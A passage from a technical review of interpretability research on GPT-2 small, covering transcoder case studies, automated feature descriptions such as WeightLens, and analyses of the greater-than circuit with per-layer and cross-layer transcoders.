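These rules leave a loophole because features in the layer 0 transcoder mostly respond to single tokens, so anyone who knows which ones are active can use their de-embeddings to reconstruct much of the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also ran restricted studies, in which they did not look at which layer 0 features were active. They could still rank layer 0 features by their input-invariant weights to a later feature, but they did not know whether the top-ranked ones had fired. Their results table lists seven of the nine studies as restricted. They write "six of the eight" in their main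 text, but the table is the safer source because it names every study.

Even the restricted studies use data. They begin with prompts that strongly activate the feature, and they use the activations of transcoder features above layer 0.

### A semicolon in a citation

The study that Dunefsky and colleagues describe most fully, an unrestricted one, concerns tc8[355], their notation for feature 355 of the layer 8 transcoder. Among the first 12,800 prompts of the dataset, they found 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. They picked one where it fired at 11.91 on token 37, and ran the path search. The main contributions came from that token and several earlier ones:

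| Token | Evidence | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two layer 0 features whose top de-embeddings are variants of ";" | Semicolon |
| 36 | A layer 0 feature with de-embeddings such as 1973 and 1971 | Year |
| 35 | A layer 6 feature with large weights from two layer 0 surname features | Surname |
| 31 | A layer 0 feature whose top de-embedding is "(" | Opening bracket |

Of the two surname features behind the guess for token 35, one had de-embeddings like "kowski" and "chenko", and the other had English surnames like "Burnett" and "Hawkins".

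On the first prompt, features for an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested a list of references in an academic text. The circuit for a second prompt contained the same semicolon and bracket features, another feature for years, and a feature with "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" among its top de-embeddings. Information about the year came through head 5.6 on the first prompt and head 2.9 on the second, so neither circuit alone would have shown how that information usually reaches the feature being identified.

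Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations and then looked at the text. The first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other strongly activating passages also fit the guess.

The revealed text also corrects the reading of token 35, which must have been the comma after "Poeck", not a surname. The path search had found layer 0 features for "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34, and the year was at token 36. The layer 6 feature was active on the comma, presumably because an attention head had already copied information about the surname there. This did not affect the guess, which required only that a surname came before the year.

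### All nine results

| Feature | Guess | What the activating text showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| tc8[355] | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| tc8[1447], restricted | The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| tc8[6569], restricted | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| tc8[4911], restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
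| tc8[6414], restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| tc8[235] | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| tc8[2725], restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| tc8[479], restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A local context feature | Failure |
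| tc8[9030], restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects such as chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |

The researchers judged the results themselves. They counted tc8[6414] as a success because they had correctly predicted that it would be hard to interpret. That is a fair prediction, but they identified the roles of only four features, not five, both clearly and correctly.

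In the other four studies, they were mostly wrong about how broad the feature was. They expected tc8[235] to cover synonyms that don't activate it, and they thought tc8[9030] was about one science when it covers several. These mistakes are easy to make with only a few prompts, because a circuit traced on a sentence about biology will contain biology features even if a sentence about chemistry would also activate the feature being studied.

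The "All" feature was the easiest to identify. On the traced prompt, one layer 7 feature at the current token contributed 3.5, while nothing from earlier tokens contributed more than 0.23. That layer 7 feature's top input-invariant connection was to a layer 0 feature for "All".

Identifying the interview feature required context from earlier tokens. At the current token, the circuits pointed to "interview", "interviewed" and "spoke", so it was unclear whether the word was a noun or a verb. The circuits one token back showed nothing useful. Two tokens back, the route through head 2.2 led to layer 0 features for "In", and three tokens back, head 4.9 led to "allegedly" and "reportedly". These results were all consistent with the phrase "said in an interview". On a second prompt, the same two heads led to the same layer 0 features.

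Nine features from one layer are too few to estimate a success rate for the whole model. Dunefsky and colleagues also did not run the same exercise with neurons or SAE features, so the results do not show how much of the success is due to transcoders.

### The feature that depends on its context

For tc8[479], most of the input came from many earlier tokens through attention heads. On the first of three prompts, one path led through head 8.5 to a layer 7 feature with large weights from layer 0 features for "estimate" and "estimated". Other paths were harder to interpret. When the researchers pulled the feature's encoder vector back through two heads to token 57, the top layer 0 features had de-embeddings like "spree", "havoc" and "frenzy", along with "amounts" and "massive". A different pair of heads led to features with de-embeddings like "total", "comparable" and "averaging".

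The second prompt seemed to contain a phrase like "with an estimated length", and the third a phrase like "estimated yearly revenue". The final guess, "with a total estimated", matched several of the strongest examples, but many of the weaker ones looked quite different. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that this was a local context feature, their term for a feature that responds to the surrounding wording instead of to a particular token. They add that they might have realized this earlier from the large role of attention in every circuit.

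Across the studies, connections through attention were harder to interpret than connections at the same token. The restricted rules probably made this worse. Ranking layer 0 features by weight shows only what a head could carry from a token, so without activations to check against, "havoc" looks as relevant as "amounts". De-embeddings of layer 0 features also show little of what earlier attention layers have brought to the source token from other tokens. The method still worked for the interview feature, which also relied on attention. This may be because the feature's own token made a strong, readable contribution that the context only had to refine.

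### Two checks with every earlier MLP replaced

After making their guesses in the two unrestricted studies, Dunefsky and colleagues noticed something in each feature's activating text that they had not found in the circuits. They wrote a pair of prompts to test each observation, then measured the feature's activation in the original model and again with transcoders replacing all the MLPs before the feature.

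| Feature | Prompt | Original model | Earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| tc8[355] | "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| tc8[355] | "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |
| tc8[235] | "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| tc8[235] | "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

Many of the citation feature's top examples had a comma before the year, but no circuit had included a comma feature, so this pair tests whether the comma matters. It makes almost no difference, which supports leaving it out of the circuits. The comma matters equally little in the version with transcoders, but the activation there drops to about 40% of its original value. Someone who traced this circuit would identify the right pattern but couldn't account for most of the feature's strength.

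All the top examples for the other feature used "caught" as a participle, as in "was caught", not as a simple past tense. In the original model, the feature's activation is about 25 times as high on "He was caught" as on "He caught the ball". GPT-2 cannot look ahead, so when it processes "caught" the prompts differ only in the word "was". With transcoders, the activation on the participle is still high, but it is less than twice the activation on the past tense. The transcoders have lost most of whatever keeps the activation low in "He caught the ball". When the researchers searched for paths through "was", they found head 1.0 and some mild contributions from features for that word, so the transcoder circuits retain part of the distinction.

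In these checks, errors can accumulate across the eight replaced layers. They do not accumulate in the same way in the path search, because each transcoder there reads the original model's activations. This makes the checks a harsher test than the case studies. The checks cover only two features, with one pair of prompts each, and do not show which of the eight transcoders causes an error.

### Descriptions from weights without a human reader

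Each of the nine studies took a person some detective work, and the GPT-2 small transcoders have almost 300,000 features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automate a simple version of the procedure for transcoders, which they call WeightLens. It works through the layers in order and does the following for each feature:

1. Compute the feature's de-embedding and keep only the tokens with unusually high scores. For GPT-2 the cutoff is four standard deviations.
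2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually large input-invariant weights to this one, and add the tokens that already describe them to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and discard it if the feature does not fire.

The description consists of the remaining tokens, with inflected forms of a word merged. A user can add the tokens whose output scores the feature raises, but WeightLens cannot check those.

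The third step deals with accidental connections. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B fires mostly on insects that live on plants, yet one of its strongest weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Running the model once gives evidence for the insect interpretation that can't be found in the weights alone. The second step was useful for another Gemma feature, which fires on "all". Its direct de-embedding gave "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but it also had a very large weight from an earlier feature for "all". Dunefsky and colleagues had similarly identified the GPT-2 feature for "All" by going through layer 7.

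WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in the GPT-2 small transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, compared with 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share drops in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in those of GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how the newer models encode token positions.

A validated description can still be incomplete. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma feature as firing on Python plotting code. The feature also fires on the token "receptor", which passed the test and is common in the passages that activate the feature strongly. The tokens "plots" and "plotted" had strong support in the weights but failed because neither activates the feature on its own. The validated description correctly includes "receptor" but leaves out plotting.

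The scores that Golimblevskaia and colleagues report show the same weakness. They used a language model to judge WeightLens descriptions of Gemma-2-2B features in ten layers, along with two sets of descriptions that language models had written from activating passages. "Clarity" measures whether a language model can use the description to write new text that activates the feature. WeightLens scored higher than both alternatives in all ten layers (0.67 against 0.61 and 0.51 in layer 0). "Purity" measures whether the feature fires mainly on text that fits the description. WeightLens scored lower than both alternatives in all ten layers (0.50 against 0.60 and 0.64 in layer 0). So the tokens it lists tend to activate the feature, but other text does too. These scores are for Gemma and may not carry over to the GPT-2 descriptions.

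WeightLens tests tokens in isolation, so it suits a feature like "All" but cannot express "a semicolon inside a citation". For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second tool, CircuitLens, which reads the text that activates the feature. It hides all tokens except those that contributed to the feature directly or through attention heads, groups the passages by the circuits that activated the feature, and has a language model describe each group.

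Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied how many features have a readable token description in SAEs for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. One of their measures takes the ten tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most, and checks whether they resemble each other in spelling and in embedding, and whether the scores concentrate on a few tokens. About a quarter of the Gemma features passed, though that figure depends on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose. Readable features were more common in early and late layers than in the middle, and this pattern hardly changed when they varied the cutoffs. They did not study GPT-2 small, and the WeightLens result suggests that its middle layers may differ.

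A language model's classifications mostly matched Liu and Deng's (mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this checked only whether the tokens belong together, not whether they predict when the feature fires. In two of the models, Liu and Deng also tested how removing a feature affects the output. Removing one with a coherent token list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and the model, compared with at most 0.13 for comparable features without such a list.

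They also used the weights to find features that influence where the next layer's heads attend. Removing one of these features typically changed that attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature. Neither a list of tokens nor a circuit that treats attention weights as fixed can describe this role.

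## The greater-than circuit with one transcoder per layer

Dunefsky and colleagues also applied their method to a behaviour that other researchers had already traced, so the results could be compared with an earlier explanation, which the nine features in the blind studies lacked. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, identified the heads and MLPs responsible and then examined the individual neurons of MLP10. Dunefsky and colleagues studied MLP10 again with a transcoder, so features and neurons can be compared on the same task.

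### The task and its metric

Hanna and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They varied the noun, using 120 that name things with a duration, and chose start years from several centuries. YY stands for the last two digits of the start year. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most of these years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so a prompt can stop after the century and the model can predict the rest of the end year. They excluded some common years, such as 1700, that are single tokens.

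Their main metric is the probability difference. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year $y$, it equals

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the start year is 1741 and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Next token | 40 | 41 | 42 | 45 | 60 | Not a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

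The years after 41 have a total probability of 0.80 and the years up to and including 41 have 0.10, so the probability difference is 0.70. The remaining 0.10 is in neither total, so the difference would stay below 0.90 however the model divided the other 0.90 among the years.

A model that always answered 99 would score 1 for every start year up to 98 without comparing anything. To catch this, Hanna and colleagues also measured cutoff sharpness, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. In the example, it is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. For a model that always answered 99, it would be zero for nearly every start year.

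On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely answer was always a valid year. The probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, possibly because the model has learned how long wars and pilgrimages usually last.

### Heads bring the year and MLPs compare it

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit with path patching, which gives a component the input from a different prompt but lets the change reach the output only along a chosen path. Their replacement prompts had 01 in place of YY. Almost every year is later than 01, so a component that normally favours years after 1732 will also favour earlier ones when given this input, and the probability difference drops. Changing only the path from MLP10 to the logits, for example, measures MLP10's direct effect and leaves MLP11's input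 as it was.

The largest direct effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. But an MLP at the final token has no access to other positions, so attention heads must bring YY there. Further patching showed that MLP9 relies on head 9.1 and MLP8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

Hanna and colleagues then asked what each component writes. They multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn the final residual stream into logits. The result is the component's direct logit attribution (DLA), its direct effect on the score of each possible next token. (They call the technique the logit lens. It ignores the final LayerNorm, but path patching, which includes it, gave the same patterns at a different scale.) The heads mostly raise the score of YY itself, so they pass on the start year without comparing it to anything. The comparison appears in the MLPs:

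| MLP | Drop in performance, direct path | Drop, paths through later MLPs | Pattern in its DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Follows YY itself, with no greater-than pattern |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Raises years after YY |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Raises years after YY |
| 11 | not given | none possible | Raises roughly the first 50 years after YY |

To test the whole circuit, the researchers ran the real prompts through its paths and the 01 prompts through everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's score. When they did the opposite, it fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient, and the model cannot do the task without it. They also traced the circuit back to the text and found that the heads get their information about YY mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer 0 heads. The extended circuit scored 71.5%.

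How the MLPs carry out the comparison remained less clear. Hanna and colleagues projected the MLPs' inputs onto two dimensions and found the prompts arranged in order of start year. A comparison could seemingly use this ordering, but removing those dimensions hardly affected performance. Erasing all linearly readable information about YY from the heads' output still left a probability difference of 64.7%.

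### No single neuron can do it

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of MLP10's 3,072 neurons. MLP10 suits this approach because most of its effect on the answer is direct. Patching most of the neurons made almost no difference.

None of the important neurons can compute greater-than alone, because a neuron's activation only scales the fixed vector it writes. If that vector raises the scores of 50 to 99, the neuron can raise them more for some start years than for others, but it cannot shift the range to start at 71 when the war began in 1770. Moving the cutoff requires a different mixture of active neurons.

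Individual neurons have quite different patterns. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of later years whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, but has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in the last decade or so of the century, where few valid answers remain. The sum of the top ten neurons' contributions roughly implements greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the scores consistently step up between YY and the year after it.

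This explains how neurons can produce the right output together, but it involves many overlapping patterns and gives no short description of what each neuron detects.

### Features for ranges of years

Dunefsky and colleagues looked for a simpler description in the MLP10 transcoder. They ran GPT-2 small on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit number, and selected the MLP10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts. High variance is a sensible sign of involvement because a feature that is equally active for every start year carries no information about YY. However, this criterion would miss a feature that, like the fourth neuron above, always promotes later years, even though such a feature helps to produce valid answers.

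The researchers then examined which inputs should excite each selected MLP10 feature and how the feature affects the output. For the inputs, they used the weight-based scores through head 9.1, which rate how strongly each possible YY should excite the feature. The layer 0 features with the largest weights along this route had two-digit numbers as their top de-embeddings. For the output, they used the feature's DLA, which gives every possible answer a score. Both are lists of 100 numbers, and the researchers could compute them without running a prompt once they had chosen the feature and the head.

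Together, the two lists suggest a simple mechanism:

1. At the token YY, layer 0 features for that number fire.
2. Head 9.1 attends from the final "17" to YY and copies information about the number.
3. At the final token, the MLP10 features whose range includes YY fire.
4. Their decoder vectors raise the logits of later years.

Like a single neuron, a transcoder feature writes one fixed vector, so the cutoff has to come from several features with different ranges. In an invented example, feature A fires with strength 1 on start years 10 to 39 and adds 1 to the logit of every year from 40 on. Feature B fires with strength 1 on start years 30 to 59 and adds 1 to the logit of every year from 60 on.

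| Start year | Active features | Added to 40–59 | Added to 60–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1725 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 1735 | A and B | 1 | 2 |
| 1745 | B | 0 | 1 |

The boost begins at 40 for 1725 and at 60 for 1745, although neither feature changes what it writes. The approximation is coarse, since 46 to 59 are valid answers for 1745 but are not boosted. More features with closely spaced ranges would narrow such gaps, and the other MLPs in the circuit could too.

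The mechanism also bears on whether GPT-2 small has a general representation of numerical order or only looks up which years are later than YY, a question Hanna and colleagues left open. They placed the model somewhere in between, partly because it fails at related tasks such as completing "17YY is smaller than 17". Features that each cover a range of start years and favour a set of answers look more like a lookup table with broad, overlapping entries than like arithmetic. This is only an interpretation, because a general representation of order could also make the features respond to unbroken ranges.

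### Which parts were already known

The older circuit included both MLP10 and head 9.1. Dunefsky and colleagues studied MLP10 because earlier work had found it important, so finding year-dependent features there is weak evidence that it matters. The number features behind head 9.1 are better evidence. The transcoders were not trained on this task, and the large weights between number features and year-range features support the idea that the head carries the start year. The starting point in layer 0 also fits the finding that the heads get their information about YY mostly from early MLPs.

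The two studies agree less closely on how these parts connect. When Hanna and colleagues patched the inputs of MLP10, they found that it relied mostly on MLP8 and MLP9. In their account, head 9.1 mainly feeds MLP9 and contributes directly to the logits. The scores computed from the transcoder weights instead measure a direct connection from the head to MLP10. This connection may well exist, because the head's output stays in the residual stream, where MLP10 can read it. But the scores leave out whatever MLP8 and MLP9 have added at the final token, and the older evidence suggests that MLP10 depends mostly on those additions.

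The transcoder adds a short list of units with readable inputs and outputs. A researcher could compute the same weights through head 9.1 for neurons, and Hanna and colleagues got similar information from data by measuring how active each neuron was for each start year. The case for using features instead of neurons therefore depends on how few features the task needs.

### Keeping only the top units

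Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by keeping only the top $k$ features of the MLP10 transcoder, setting the others to zero and measuring the probability difference. They did the same with the neurons of the original MLP10. With fewer than 24 units, the features do better than the neurons, so they are the better choice for understanding as much of the behaviour as possible from, say, ten units.

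The 24th feature, tc10[5315], then causes a sharp drop in the score. Dunefsky and colleagues also plot the curve without this feature, which shows how the other features perform together.

Leaving out tc10[5315] is reasonable as a diagnosis, but it weakens the comparison with neurons. The researchers could identify the feature as harmful only after seeing the result, and neurons would also do better without the ones that lower the score. There are two possible explanations for the drop. The original MLP10 might push the answer in the wrong direction at this point while other parts of the same MLP make up for it, in which case tc10[5315] belongs in an honest description of the circuit. Or the feature might be a flaw in the transcoder, which was trained to imitate MLP10 on general text, not on dates. We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

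Even with all its features, the transcoder does not match the original model's performance, whereas keeping all 3,072 neurons restores the original MLP exactly. Features are therefore more useful than neurons for short descriptions of what MLP10 contributes to this task, but they cannot account for all of it.

Several aspects of the test may also favour the features at small $k$:

- Setting a unit to zero is a larger change for neurons. Most transcoder features are already at zero on any given token, and the transcoder's constant output term stays in place. GPT-2's neurons usually have small nonzero activations even when they are not responding to anything, and zeroing thousands of them removes the sum of those small contributions. Hanna and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing activations with their values on the 01 prompts.
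- The transcoder offers 24,576 features to choose from, eight times the number of neurons. With more candidates, the best few are likely to fit any particular task better, even if the units are no more natural in general.
- The metric does not require a comparison. A unit that always favours late years raises the probability difference for most start years, as the model that always answers 99 shows. Cutoff sharpness would help to separate such units from ones that respond to YY.

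These points mean that the crossing point at 24 units depends on the test's design, so the number should not be given much weight. They don't show that neurons would win a fairer test. The two kinds of unit may also overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) matched many transcoder features to single neurons in late layers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, so some of the useful features in MLP10 could be close copies of neurons in the earlier account.

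The test replaces only MLP10, so the curve measures how much a few features can add to a model that retains most of its circuit. The attention heads still bring the start year to the final token, and MLPs 8, 9 and 11 still contribute to the comparison with all their neurons. The curve therefore doesn't show that a couple of dozen features can perform the greater-than task on their own.

### One sentence template

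All 100 prompts use the same template, and they include a few start years that Hanna and colleagues had avoided, such as 1799, for which no two-digit answer is valid. These few prompts can hardly change an average over 100. The single template is a bigger limitation, which also applies to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later study with a cross-layer transcoder.

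Other wordings are worth testing because Hanna and colleagues had found that how well their circuit worked depended on the prompt. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance when the sentence said that something started in 17YY and ended in 17-something, and 88.9% when it gave a price range from $17YY to $17-something. For a rising list of years it recovered 67.8%, but adding MLP7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

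They also found sentences in which the circuit gives the wrong answer. If a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the missing number should be smaller than YY, but GPT-2 small still assigns higher probability to larger numbers, through the same circuit.

The feature-level mechanism may explain this mistake. In the path from the number features through head 9.1 to MLP10, only the head's attention pattern clearly depends on the rest of the sentence, and the analysis takes that pattern as given. If head 9.1 also attends to YY in the reversed sentence, it will bring much the same information to the final token, and the same range features should fire and make later years more likely. Dunefsky and colleagues did not test this, which would require only running the reversed prompts and listing the MLP10 features that respond to them.

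## The greater-than circuit with cross-layer transcoders

The MLP10 analysis replaced a single layer, so it could not show how the greater-than computation develops across layers. Replacing all twelve MLPs would show more, but if each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature can appear many times in one circuit. Researchers at Anthropic designed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge these copies. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, trained CLTs on GPT-2 small and tested the best one on the greater-than task, because earlier work had already explained much of how the model does it.

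### Merging a chain of copies

Suppose MLP3 writes a direction that represents "Copenhagen", and MLPs 4 to 8 each detect that direction and add more of it. Each layer's transcoder has to predict everything its MLP writes, so the transcoders for layers 3 to 8 each need their own Copenhagen feature. Per-layer transcoders therefore tend to rediscover a persistent feature at each layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, and the circuit in this example has six nodes for one feature.

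Ameisen and colleagues found such a chain in their 18-layer model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, one path of length 7 consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. A CLT replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path from the text to the output was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Merging also makes tracing more robust, because a chain of per-layer copies can't be traced back past a layer whose transcoder lacks the feature.

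A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for each later one. For a single token, let $x^{(l)}$ be the input to the MLP at layer $l$ and $y^{(l)}$ its output. The feature activations and the reconstruction are

$$a^{(l)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{(l)}\,x^{(l)}\right)$$

$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=0}^{l} W_{dec}^{(k\to l)}\,a^{(k)}$$

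JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The second equation is the difference from a per-layer transcoder, which would keep only the term $k=l$. Training covers all layers together and minimises

$$\sum_{l}\lVert \hat{y}^{(l)}-y^{(l)}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{(l)}\rVert\,a_i^{(l)}\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{(l)}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes closer to counting active features than a plain sum of activations does.

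The extra decoders make CLTs large. In GPT-2 small, a layer 0 feature has twelve decoder vectors and a layer 11 feature has one, so the CLT needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12. At the size Goodfire chose, the encoders and decoders together have about 3.4 billion weights, nearly thirty times as many as GPT-2 small has.

### The attribution graph

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph with four kinds of node:

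- the features active at each token
- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens
- the logits of the likeliest next tokens
- error nodes, one for each layer and token, which hold whatever part of the MLP's output the CLT did not reconstruct

An error node sends connections to later nodes but receives none, so tracing stops there.

The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the attribution described earlier, now summed over all the layers to which $s$ writes before $t$ reads. For two features at the same token, the input-invariant weight is

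$$V_{st}=\left(\sum_{k=l_s}^{l_t-1} d_s^{(k)}\right)\cdot e_t$$

Here $l_s$ and $l_t$ are the layers at which features $s$ and $t$ read, $d_s^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for layer $k$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$.

The graph describes what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. It replaces the MLPs with CLT features, but adds each layer's error back as a constant and keeps the attention weights and LayerNorm scales from the original run. It therefore reproduces GPT-2's output exactly on the traced prompt, however poor the CLT is. A full replacement model has no such corrections, so running it shows how well the features do by themselves.

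To measure how much of a graph the features explain, the same team takes the absolute values of the edges and scales the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. For example, if the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for an input that comes from a feature, even if error nodes feed that feature.

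### One graph for the year 1711

Goodfire trained its CLTs on 100 million tokens of web text. Each CLT has 49,152 features per layer, 589,824 in total, and uses a plain ReLU for simplicity. The best one has an L0 of 79. If this counts active features across all layers, as Anthropic's figure of 88 for its 18-layer model does, only six or seven features are active per layer on a typical token.

Goodfire also reports a token accuracy of 59% and calls it consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original model on half of the test prompts. If Goodfire's figure measures the same thing, the full replacement model disagrees with GPT-2 about the most likely next token about 40% of the time. Goodfire does not report how well the replacement model performs the greater-than task.

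The researchers built one graph, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Most of its features form a route from the token "11" to the final token, and they are densest in the later layers. For each of the ten likeliest answers, the researchers took the 16 features with the largest direct attributions, 160 before removing duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts, one for each start year, and computed each feature's direct logit attribution for every possible two-digit answer. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, so they summed these before computing the attributions.

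They chose nine features to describe in detail:

| Feature | Layer | Start years that activate it | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | No clear dependence | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 407684 | 8 | No clear dependence | Above about 15 |
| 451291 | 9 | Some years have no effect | Mostly above 39 |
| 461858 | 9 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 | Around 11 |
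| 402486 | 8 | Below 27 | The same low range |
| 399423 | 8 | Odd years | Even numbers |
| 456115 | 9 | Not given | Multiples of 5 |
| 475549 | 9 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

(Goodfire gives the layer only for feature 425104. The others follow from the feature numbers if the numbering runs through the layers in order.)

The first feature in the table has the largest attribution to the answer 18. In ordinary text it fires just before later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals, while 407684 also fires before large prices, percentages and measurements. On the evidence from the 100 prompts, these two features favour late answers without comparing anything. Goodfire reads such passages as signs of a greater-than computation and is puzzled that the features hardly respond to the start year, but a feature that predicts a large number would also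 fire before large numbers.

The strangest feature, 399423, ranks sixth of 146 for the answer 20. In ordinary text, it fires just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case, but it could equally be polysemantic.

An intervention could help decide this, such as suppressing the feature and checking whether odd answers become more likely after odd start years. Goodfire reports no interventions on any feature, so the graph remains a hypothesis about which features GPT-2's answers depend on. Ameisen and colleagues also treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them with experiments on the original model.

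### Comparison with the heads, MLPs and MLP10 features

The cross-layer and per-layer results broadly agree. Feature 461858 works much like the year-range features that Dunefsky and colleagues found in MLP10, and in both studies the cutoff would have to come from a combination of features. Both studies also found a feature that works against the task. In the MLP10 test, tc10[5315] lowers the score, while feature 402486 favours small numbers after small start years.

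Goodfire also reports features that favour late answers whatever the start year. The MLP10 study would have missed these because it selected features by variance. One of the important MLP10 neurons does the same, so features 425104 and 407684 fit the neuron-level account rather well. The features for parity, multiples of 5 and final digits have no clear counterpart in either earlier study.

Some of the difference comes from using one prompt. A feature for start years in the 60s cannot appear in a graph for 1711, while one that fires only on 11 can. This is why Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire and other organisations. They also attribute the narrow features partly to the sparsity penalty, which can split a smooth arrangement of numbers into many separate cases. So the feature for 11 is weak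 evidence that GPT-2 itself has a special rule for that year.

The mapping onto the older circuit is much less complete. All nine features read at layers 7 to 9 and can write to every MLP output from there up to layer 11. This range covers MLPs 8 to 11, the most important ones in the older account. Goodfire does not say how much each feature contributes to each MLP. It also does not separate the routes through different heads, so it does not recover head 9.1 or the six earlier heads that feed MLP8.

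Features that read at layers 7 and 8 cannot get the start year from head 9.1, because that head writes at a later layer. Any information they have about 1711 must come through earlier heads. The per-layer weights that Dunefsky and colleagues computed all run through head 9.1, so only the layer 9 features could be part of that route.

Goodfire looked only at features on the final token, because direct logit attribution applies there. It therefore did not study how the noun affects the answer, although a pilgrimage should presumably end sooner than a war. Goodfire suggests that combining graphs from many start years might remove distracting features and bring the result closer to the older circuit.

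### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip a step?

A more basic problem is that merging copies and skipping steps look the same to the training loss. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, the write-up of a one-week research project, shows this with a network whose algorithm the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Layer 0 has four neurons:

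$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For instance, if $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ equal 1, so $i$ is 1. If $d$ is also true, $g$ and $i$ drop to 0.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any layer 1 features. Eight layer 0 features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected cases where one half was false. Their second decoder vectors wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder was equally accurate, but its layer 1 features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. Cutting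 the connection between the two layers destroys the answer in the real network, but the CLT's circuit contains no such connection.

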